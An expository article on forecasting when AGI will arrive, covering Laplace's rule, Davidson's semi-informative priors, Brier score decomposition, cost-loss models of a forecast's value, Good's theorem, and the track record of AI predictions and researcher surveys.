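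Starting the count of failures at a later date always raises the estimate. If the count starts today, there are no failures yet, and the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years (10/11). It would have given researchers in 1956 the same 91%. With so few failures, the length of a trial also matters. The estimate is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. These absurd numbers all arise because the rule assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial.

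### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) replaced that 50% with a more believable prior. A prior is the probability someone holds before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson asks what a person could reasonably believe in 2021 after going into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how much research and computing power is going into AI, and that AGI hasn't arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

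If the first year's chance of success is 1/*N*, the formula in his basic version becomes

*m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2025, using several starting dates that Davidson considers, plus 2012.

| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
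| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | AI became a field of research | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | Deep learning took off | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 barely changes the estimate, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. In practice, the start date and the first-year chance are linked. A forecaster who thinks a new era began in 2012 probably also thinks that AGI had started to look feasible by then. She might give that year a 1/20 chance, which would make her probability for the next decade 23%.

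Davidson has a good reply to the seemingly serious problem in the row for 5000 BC. Technology advances much faster now than it did in the ancient world, so an ancient year shouldn't count as a full attempt. He tried weighting the years by population, by economic growth and by technological progress, and the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1/300, that lowered his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

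The choice of first-year chance matters much more, and he drew on four sets of past cases to make it.

| Past cases | First-year chance they suggest | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | He lists 11 successes, which leaves out the failures |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | He assumes there are ten, and guesses that fewer than one in 20 will succeed within a decade |
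| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | He counts only two |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. He considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant. Their median time from start to success is 75 years, though he knows his list is biased towards projects that worked. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, and called all four arguments fairly weak. He wrote that someone else could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

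Davidson also stopped treating every calendar year as an equal trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in years of researchers' work. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same answer as before. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained more trials than usual, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single system. That power was growing even faster, and the estimate rose to 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later start.

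He then combined the three kinds of trial, starting with a 30% weight on each and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. Versions that gave AGI a high probability of arriving before 2020 lost weight because it hadn't arrived. As a simpler example, suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks that first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 are equally plausible. After 64 years without AGI, she should weight them at about 7%, 36% and 56%. Her probability of AGI by 2036 should then be 5.4%, rather than the 9.5% she would get by keeping equal weights.

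Davidson's central estimate, published in March 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Consistently cautious choices gave 1%, and consistently aggressive choices gave 18%. For 2100, the central estimate was 20%, the cautious one 5% and the aggressive one 35%. He concluded that decades of failure are good evidence against AGI being easy but poor evidence that it is hundreds of years away. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

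### What the reviewers disputed

Three sets of academic reviewers commented on the report before publication, and they mostly objected to the form of its estimate rather than arguing for a higher or lower number. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the 7.3% in Davidson's draft was far too precise for such a vague question and such subjective inputs. They wanted a wider range, or perhaps a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, was also uncomfortable with using a single probability measure, although he called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen.

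The economist Robin Hanson objected to the shape of the probability distribution in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020). In Davidson's basic model, the chance of success is highest in the first year and falls with each year that passes without success. If AGI needs a long series of advances, the true distribution might instead be concentrated around some later date, with almost no probability in the early years. Hanson argued that the model's error would then be smallest near the median and largest for the earliest dates. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance by 2036 falls in that early period.

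Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He held the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, and the chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 6.9% with 100. It rose because these models move probability from the first decades to later ones, and the first decades had passed by 2020. But the result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain, and the person in isolation has to allow for there being only one. Someone who could see in 2020 that many were still missing should have given a lower probability for the next few years. Davidson agreed that his framework's near-term probabilities were too high for this reason. He calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025.

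In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI rated the report the best of the "outside-view" models, which forecast from comparable past cases rather than from the details of AI.

### A wider answer

The reference-class problem widens the range of estimates, often by enough to make them useless for a particular decision. They still carry some information, because people can give reasons for preferring one reference class to another, as Davidson did when he discounted ancient years and when he rejected a 50% chance of success in the first year. After those arguments, reasonable choices still give estimates from 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $200 million if AGI arrived by then. It is worth taking if the chance is above 0.5%, so every estimate in the range supports it. If it would save only $10 million, the chance must be above 10%, and only some of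 the estimates support it.

Even with a well-chosen reference class, a base rate calculated in 2020 from the number of failed years would have given the same probability whether AGI was going to arrive in 2027 or in 2127. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning gives the same probability on wet days and dry ones. Counting research and computing power makes the estimate respond to how much effort people are making, but not to how well that effort is working.

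Current forecasts rely heavily on evidence about how well AI development is working. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gave a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037. Davidson's framework, with his 2021 inputs, gives about 5% for a very similar milestone by that date. Faster growth in computing power than he assumed could explain some of the gap. Most of the rest must come from what AI systems have learned to do, which the person in isolation never hears about.

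## How bad must a forecast be before it is worth nothing?

A forecaster who follows what AI systems can do may still misread the evidence. Even if her dates turn out badly wrong, her forecast can contain information. Meteorologists can measure a forecast's accuracy and its information separately, and work out whether it is good enough to act on.

### Splitting a forecaster's score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by stating a probability they didn't believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On today's scale, which halves Brier's original numbers, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

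Suppose an event of some kind happens with frequency *f*, and a forecaster always gives it probability *p*. Her average score is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another controls only the (*p* − *f*)² part of her score, where *p* is her forecast and *f* is the base rate. That part is zero when *p* equals *f*, so exaggeration can only hurt her. Brier pointed out that she should therefore state the base rate every time.

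The score alone can still mislead. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 30% every morning scores 0.21. The more informative one, who says 90% before wet days and 60% before dry ones, scores 0.255, which is worse. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published what *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first method of separating the parts of such a score:

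Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

The calculation groups events by the probability the forecaster gave them. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate, *b*. Base-rate uncertainty, which the forecaster can't affect, is *b*(1 − *b*), the score for stating *b* every time.

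Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts about AI, in which 20 of the events happened.

| Stated probability | Events | How many happened | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 15 (30%) | (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 | (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 |
| 40% | 50 | 5 (10%) | (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 | (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 |
| Average | | 20% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

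The base-rate uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the forecaster scores 0.17 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.32. That is twice the 0.16 he would have got by always saying 20%, and worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. But a listener who knows this record can read his 80% as 30% and his 40% as 10%. The adjusted forecasts score 0.15, slightly better than the base rate.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that statisticians agree on what the three terms mean but still disagree about their exact form. It defines miscalibration as the amount by which relabelling improves the score (0.32 − 0.15 = 0.17) and discrimination as the amount by which the relabelled forecasts beat the base rate (0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01).

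Brier's own data had the same pattern. In 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when he gave less than 20%. Brier advised that the forecaster adjust his scale.

Forecasts carry no information only when discrimination is zero, meaning that events happen equally often whatever the forecaster says. Even someone who is certain and wrong every time provides information, because anyone who knew about the pattern could reverse each forecast and always be right. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) includes this case, in which miscalibration and discrimination both take their highest possible values.

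### When a forecast changes a decision

A forecast can carry some information and still be too weak to act on. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model, in which a person either pays a cost *C* to prepare for an event or risks a larger loss *L* if it happens. If the event has probability *q*, not preparing costs *qL* on average, so preparing is cheaper when *q* is above *C*/*L*, as Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*.

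Suppose a company can spend $10 million to prepare for AGI. If it doesn't, and AGI arrives within ten years, it will lose $40 million. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) It should prepare if the chance of AGI within ten years is above 10/40, or 25%. Its managers put the chance at 20%, so they don't prepare, and their expected cost is 20% of $40 million, or $8 million.

Now suppose they can consult a forecaster who says either "soon", meaning within ten years, or "not soon". His hit rate, *H*, is the chance that he says "soon" if AGI is coming within ten years. His false-alarm rate, *F*, is the chance that he says "soon" if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of "soon" is *H*/*F*. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the managers should multiply their odds by this ratio when they hear "soon". Their 20% probability equals odds of 1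 to 4, and the 25% they need equals odds of 1 to 3, so "soon" should change their decision only if the likelihood ratio is above 4/3.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. If *r* is the cost-loss ratio *C*/*L* and *b* is the probability before anyone hears the forecast, acting on the warnings beats never preparing when

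*H*/*F* > [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *b*)/*b*].

The expected cost of preparing whenever the forecaster says "soon" is

*C*[*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*] + *Lb*(1 − *H*).

The table applies this to several forecasters. The last column is the expected cost for managers who know the forecaster's rates and take the cheaper option after each answer.

| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "soon" | Chance of AGI after "soon" | Cost of preparing whenever he says "soon" | Cost for managers who know his rates |
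|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.5 | 27% | $7.6m | $7.6m |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.25 | 24% | $8.2m | $8.0m |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 20% | $9.0m | $8.0m |
| 0 / 1 (always wrong) | 0 | 0% | $16.0m | $2.0m |

The 0.6/0.4 forecaster is only a little better than a coin toss, but he saves the company $0.4 million on average. Even when he says "soon", there is a 73% chance that AGI won't come within ten years. Most of his warnings are therefore false alarms, but the managers are still right to act on them. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith make a similar point about Aesop's fable. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% of the alarms had been false, which suggests that they hadn't weighed the effort of turning out against the loss of the sheep.

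The 0.5/0.4 forecaster also gives the managers some information, because hearing him say "soon" should raise their estimate from 20% to about 24%. But his forecasts are worth nothing to them, because they need an estimate of 25% to justify preparing. His forecasts would be worth something to a company that could prepare for $9 million instead of $10 million. Its threshold would be 22.5%, so it would prepare when he said "soon", which would lower its expected cost from $8 million to $7.78 million.

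Real weather forecasts also help some users and not others. Richardson examined five-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. When the Centre gave probabilities instead of a yes or no, a much wider range of users benefited, because each could decide how high the probability had to be before acting. A forecaster who gives probabilities for AGI arriving by different dates offers the same advantage over one who says only "soon".

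Forecasts with an unimpressive average score can also benefit some people greatly. For heavier rain, which fell about 2% of the time, the Centre's forecasts improved on the base rate's Brier score by only 6%. Yet the users who gained most, all of whom had low cost-loss ratios, got around 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. So even if AGI forecasters barely beat a base rate, their forecasts may still be useful to some people.

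By the same formula, a warning about an unlikely event must be very strong evidence to change a decision. If the managers thought AGI had only a 1% chance of arriving within the next year, and faced the same costs, a warning would need a likelihood ratio above 33 to make them prepare. Forecasts are also less useful when precautions are very cheap, because only strong evidence that AGI won't arrive soon would stop the managers from preparing. If preparing cost $1 million, the threshold would be 2.5%, and the managers would already be preparing at 20%. Hearing "not soon" from the 0.6/0.4 forecaster would lower their estimate only to 14%, so they would have no reason to ask him.

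These comparisons use expected costs, but a company faces AGI only once and may not survive a $40 million loss. Stephenson simulated a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. A user who wanted the lowest average loss did best with a false-alarm rate of 0.08, while one who wanted to limit the losses in a bad month did best with 0.23. Cautious managers might likewise act on the 0.5/0.4 forecaster's warnings, which would cut their chance of losing $40 million from 20% to 10% and add only $0.2 million to their expected cost. Tossing a coin to decide whether to prepare would reduce the chance by the same amount but add $1 million.

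### Good's theorem

In the last column of the table, the company never expects to pay more than the $8 million it would expect to pay if it ignored the forecaster. This is an instance of a general theorem. Keynes, who gave the weight of evidence its name, asked whether people should prefer to act on a probability that rests on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing". The British statistician I. J. Good answered it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of his answer back to an unpublished note by Ramsey and to work the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published in 1931.

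Good considered someone who assigns a probability to every relevant possibility, updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem and always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Making a free observation before choosing never lowers this person's expected utility, and it raises it if some result they think possible would change their choice.

The company shows why. After hearing "soon" from the 0.6/0.4 forecaster, which happens 44% of the time, the managers would expect to pay $10 million if they prepared and $10.9 million if they didn't. After "not soon", they would expect to pay $10 million or $5.7 million. By taking the cheaper option each time, they expect to pay $7.6 million overall. They were always free to do the same thing after both answers, which would have cost $8 million, so being able to choose separately can't make them worse off. If *A* stands for the available acts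 and *E* for the possible results, the proof comes down to the inequality

Σ P(*E*) max EU(*A* | *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) EU(*A* | *E*),

where the sums run over the results and each maximum is over the acts. On the left the person picks the best act for each result, and on the right they pick one act for all of them. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

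The theorem has several conditions, and AGI forecasts can fail to meet some of them. One is that the observation must be free, and Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* counts time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money. If a company studies timelines for two years while the price of preparing doubles, that increase is part of the cost of its information.

Observing must also leave the relevant facts and options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it's dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. A widely read AGI forecast could break this condition if it persuaded investors to put more money into AI and so made AGI arrive sooner.

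Knowledge can spoil an outcome even if it changes nothing else. Schwarz gives the example of someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, until a plot summary tells them who the villain is. Such cases are probably rare in business planning, though a forecast of imminent AGI might distress someone who could do nothing about it.

The person must also expect to reason well after seeing the forecast. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so the prisoner has good reason not to look. In ordinary life, people may know that they panic at alarming forecasts or dismiss any that would be expensive to act on.

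Finally, the proof assumes that people know exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side, so if it points to 53, they can rule out everything but 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so they think the number is probably even when it is odd. The same happens in reverse for even numbers, so a person who bets on odd or even after looking will bet wrong every time, and they can work this out before they look. If this is the right account of blurred vision, which philosophers dispute, a careful person should decline the free evidence in this case. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the theorem also does not extend to people with imprecise credences, who hold a set of probabilities instead of one.

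### How a forecast does harm

Most harm from forecasts probably comes from the simpler mistake of misjudging how informative they are. The economists Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos describe people as taking information at face value when they don't consider what they would have been told if the world were different. Someone makes this mistake when they hear "AGI soon" and never ask whether the speaker would have said so even if AGI were far off.

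The forecaster who said 80% and 40% can help or hurt the managers with the same forecasts, depending on how they interpret them. Suppose they ask him about AGI, and that his record on the 100 AI questions is a good guide to his answer. If they take him at face value, they will prepare whatever he says, because 80% and 40% are both above their 25% threshold. That costs them $10 million, $2 million more than ignoring him. If they instead read his 80% as 30% and his 40% as 10%, they will prepare only if he says 80%. Their expected cost is then $7 million, $1 million less than ignoring him.

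A forecaster who says "soon" every year has a likelihood ratio of 1, so his forecasts carry no information, and he does no harm if the company knows this and ignores him. If the managers believe him, they will lose the same $10 million as they would by believing the "80%" forecaster, but relabelling his forecasts, unlike the other forecaster's, could not save them money.

Selective reporting can make useful forecasts almost worthless. Suppose a journalist consults ten forecasters, each with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, and quotes whichever is most alarmed. If AGI is coming within ten years, the chance that at least one of them says "soon" is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. If it isn't, the chance is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The quoted warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.006, so readers should hardly react to it. If the journalist had instead reported that seven said "soon" and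 three said "not soon", the likelihood ratio would have been 1.5⁴, or about 5, enough to raise the managers' estimate from 20% to 56%. This assumes that the forecasters make independent errors, but they read the same papers and one another's posts, so agreement among seven of them would be weaker evidence.

### A record for an event that happens once

Relabelling and calculating hit and false-alarm rates both require a fairly long record. If the forecaster with the 80% and 40% groups had answered only ten questions, of which two came true, random sorting would have put both in his 80% group 22% of the time. With 100 questions, random sorting would put 15 or more of the 20 events in that group only about 1% of the time.

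Until AGI arrives, the record of forecasts about it covers only periods in which it didn't come, so we can measure a forecaster's false-alarm rate but not their hit rate. The false-alarm rate alone can rule out some forecasters, because even one with a perfect hit rate needs a false-alarm rate below 75% to have a likelihood ratio above 4/3. If someone has predicted AGI within ten years at almost every opportunity since 1970, the managers in the example can ignore the latest prediction. But a record with no false alarms doesn't show that a forecaster's predictions are useful, because the forecaster may never say "soon".

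Shorter-term questions about AI can partly fill the gap. Forecasters can make dozens of predictions a year about test scores, company revenues or the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which is enough to estimate their rates of both hits and false alarms. The results are relevant to AGI only to the extent that skill at those questions carries over to a longer-term and more unusual one.

A listener can also look for signs that a forecast depends on the state of the world. Anyone can enter slower progress into a published model and see how much later it predicts AGI will arrive. A listener can ask a human forecaster what evidence would have led her to give a later date, and check whether her past estimates changed when such evidence appeared. If nothing would have changed her answer, her likelihood ratio is 1. But changing estimates in response to news isn't enough, since a forecaster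 who reacts to company publicity will do so often without learning much about when AGI is coming.

Good's theorem doesn't require the forecaster to have a track record. Ahmed and Salow apply it to a bet on the racehorse Red Rum, with a free tip available beforehand. The bettor doesn't have to think the tipster is reliable, as long as she has some opinion about how reliable he is. They add that the tip might still mislead her, because the theorem guarantees only that listening is better in expectation, according to her own probabilities. If her opinion of the tipster is wrong, she may lose by listening to him.

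Suppose the managers don't know whether their forecaster is the 0.6/0.4 kind or the useless 0.5/0.5 kind. Following him saves them $0.4 million on average if he is the useful kind and costs them an extra $1 million if he isn't. They should act on his warnings only if they are more than 71% sure that he is the useful kind, because below that the expected loss is larger than the expected saving. With a forecaster this weak, the managers need good reasons to trust him, and a sceptic is right to ask for them. If the useful kind were stronger, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, following him would cost $4.8 million, which is $3.2 million less than ignoring him, and the managers would need to be only 24% sure.

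AGI's arrival will eventually test the forecasts directly, but too late to help anyone decide whether to prepare for it. One outcome also can't separate the parts of a Brier score. The observed frequency of a single event is either 0% or 100%, so discrimination and base-rate uncertainty are both zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and we can't tell from either score whether 30% was a sensible forecast.

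Scoring a whole timeline still tests a forecaster on only one event, even though the timeline contains a probability for every date. Once AGI has arrived, the answers to "by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on are all fixed together, so they don't amount to a record of many independent forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome across all dates, and lower is again better. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years and another spreads his evenly over the next 50. If AGI arrives after five years, she scores 0.8 and he scores 12.2. If it arrives after 30 years, she scores 23.3 and he scores 4.7. These differences are large, but each comes from a single arrival date. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* extends Murphy's method to this score, but the extended method also needs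 an average over many events.

Whether AGI has arrived by a single date can still help people choose between two timelines that are far apart. Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037, while Davidson's framework gives about 5%. If AGI arrives by then, a reader's odds in favour of Kokotajlo's distribution over Davidson's should rise by a factor of about 15. If it doesn't, those odds should fall by a factor of about four. If the two forecasts were 76% and 60%, neither outcome would shift the odds by a factor of more than 1.7.

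If an early date passes without AGI, that is only weak evidence against forecasts that gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving by then. The lowest of the November 2026 estimates by AI Futures forecasters was a 35% chance before 2028. If 2028 begins without AGI, someone who had said 1% will have done better, but only by a likelihood ratio of 99 to 65, or about 1.5. Against the highest estimate, 65%, the ratio would be about 2.8. The forecasts also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments do substantially slow AI development, the lack of AGI by 2028 won't test them.

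Predicting the exact year correctly would also be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If 100 people each picked a year at random from 2027 to 2050, and AGI arrived in one of those years, about four of them would have picked the right one.

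## How accurate have forecasts of AGI and AI progress been?

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s. Until AGI arrives, we can show that a forecast was too early but not that it was too late, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence of accuracy, such as signs of bias in old predictions, changes in people's answers over time, and forecasts of smaller steps whose outcomes we already know.

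### Predictions since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. He and Sotala expected experts to predict AGI badly, because expert judgement works best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people who predict AGI may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

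Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 13 of the 33 other predictions (39%) did the same. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts seemed to predict no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

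The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction. In that column, 62 entries were marked "expert authority", a label that covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

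| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but we can't tell from this which was better informed. People who believe AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

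People who make public predictions are also an unusual sample. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries. It then compared them with surveys of similar people, whose median dates were roughly a decade later. People may be more likely to announce a prediction if its date is startling.

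AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler problem with the comparison to failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011, six of these nine predictions have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though people made the same predictions each time. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions look just like the whole collection, so people's habits probably did change, with later predictions including fewer distant dates.

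AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave less than the overall median of 30 years, but a survey of 63 researchers in the early 1970s had a median of 50. People who always say "about 30 years" may be ignoring the evidence, but a constant answer can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median about 30 years away.

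### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer a date. AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. They ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation.

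| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The results for the latest edition come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

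The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, yet the latest answers put it 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the gap exists because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the HLMI question includes an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and Portfolio describes the full automation question as asking when every occupation could be automated. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation", and of the tests that AI systems already take when they read "task".

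Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half its survey participants for the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The second group's answers have tended to imply later dates.

The researchers who run the survey also have to turn these answers into a single date. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement. For example, someone might give a 5% chance within ten years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A curve that keeps rising by half a percentage point a year reaches 50% after 100 years. A curve that assumes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, fits her answers almost as well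 but reaches 50% after 124 years. She gave no answers beyond 40 years, so her median depends on which curve the researchers choose.

Someone with a settled belief about when AGI will arrive would give consistent answers to these questions. The gaps suggest that many researchers came up with a number only when surveyed. Their answers may still contain information. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, as we would expect if researchers were reacting to the same news about AI. There is more reason to trust the direction of that movement than either date.

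Some of the 13-year shift in the 2023 survey's HLMI date could come from asking different people, because that survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. The latest survey had a response rate of 10%, compared with 21% in 2016. Its authors think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. It was published more than 18 months after it was conducted, so the 2042 date describes what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

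Forecasts in the earlier surveys moved less consistently. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. In 2019, another team surveyed 296 researchers, including some from the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that among those surveyed both times, the combined HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while those in 2016 had said 2059.

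### Tournaments, panels and prediction sites

The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months to make their forecasts, and stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. They gave only a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then.

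By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel had a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Anyone who gave that median and at least an even chance of arrival before 2100 would put at least 25% on AGI by 2047. That minimum is nearly twice the tournament's figure, with 23 fewer years for AGI to arrive. The panel's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out mainly physical jobs, and the two groups had different members. Those differences probably don't explain the whole increase, but it is too early to check either forecast against what happens.

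Some of the panel's results are also easy to misread, because the questions ask experts what share of the panel will later choose a particular description of the state of AI. In the results for 2030, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that AI had followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. The Institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. After criticism from titotal and others, it corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. An expert could answer 23% because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid, or because she is sure progress will be slower but expects about a quarter of her colleagues to misjudge it.

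Other panel forecasts should be easier to check. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. Across the panel's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts 71% of the time. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Outcomes on dozens of such questions would help show which group's forecasts to trust for the next few years.

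Metaculus's forecast for AGI has moved further than any of the surveys. In October 2022 the median was 2039, about 17 years away. A graph that Ord reproduces from 80,000 Hours shows the expected wait falling from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The forecast then moved partly back, to June 2033 in October 2025, and was October 2032 in July 2026. Changes this large may mean that forecasters respond quickly to news or that they overreact to it. If the 2026 median is about right, the early forecasts were decades too late, but that median is also an untested forecast.

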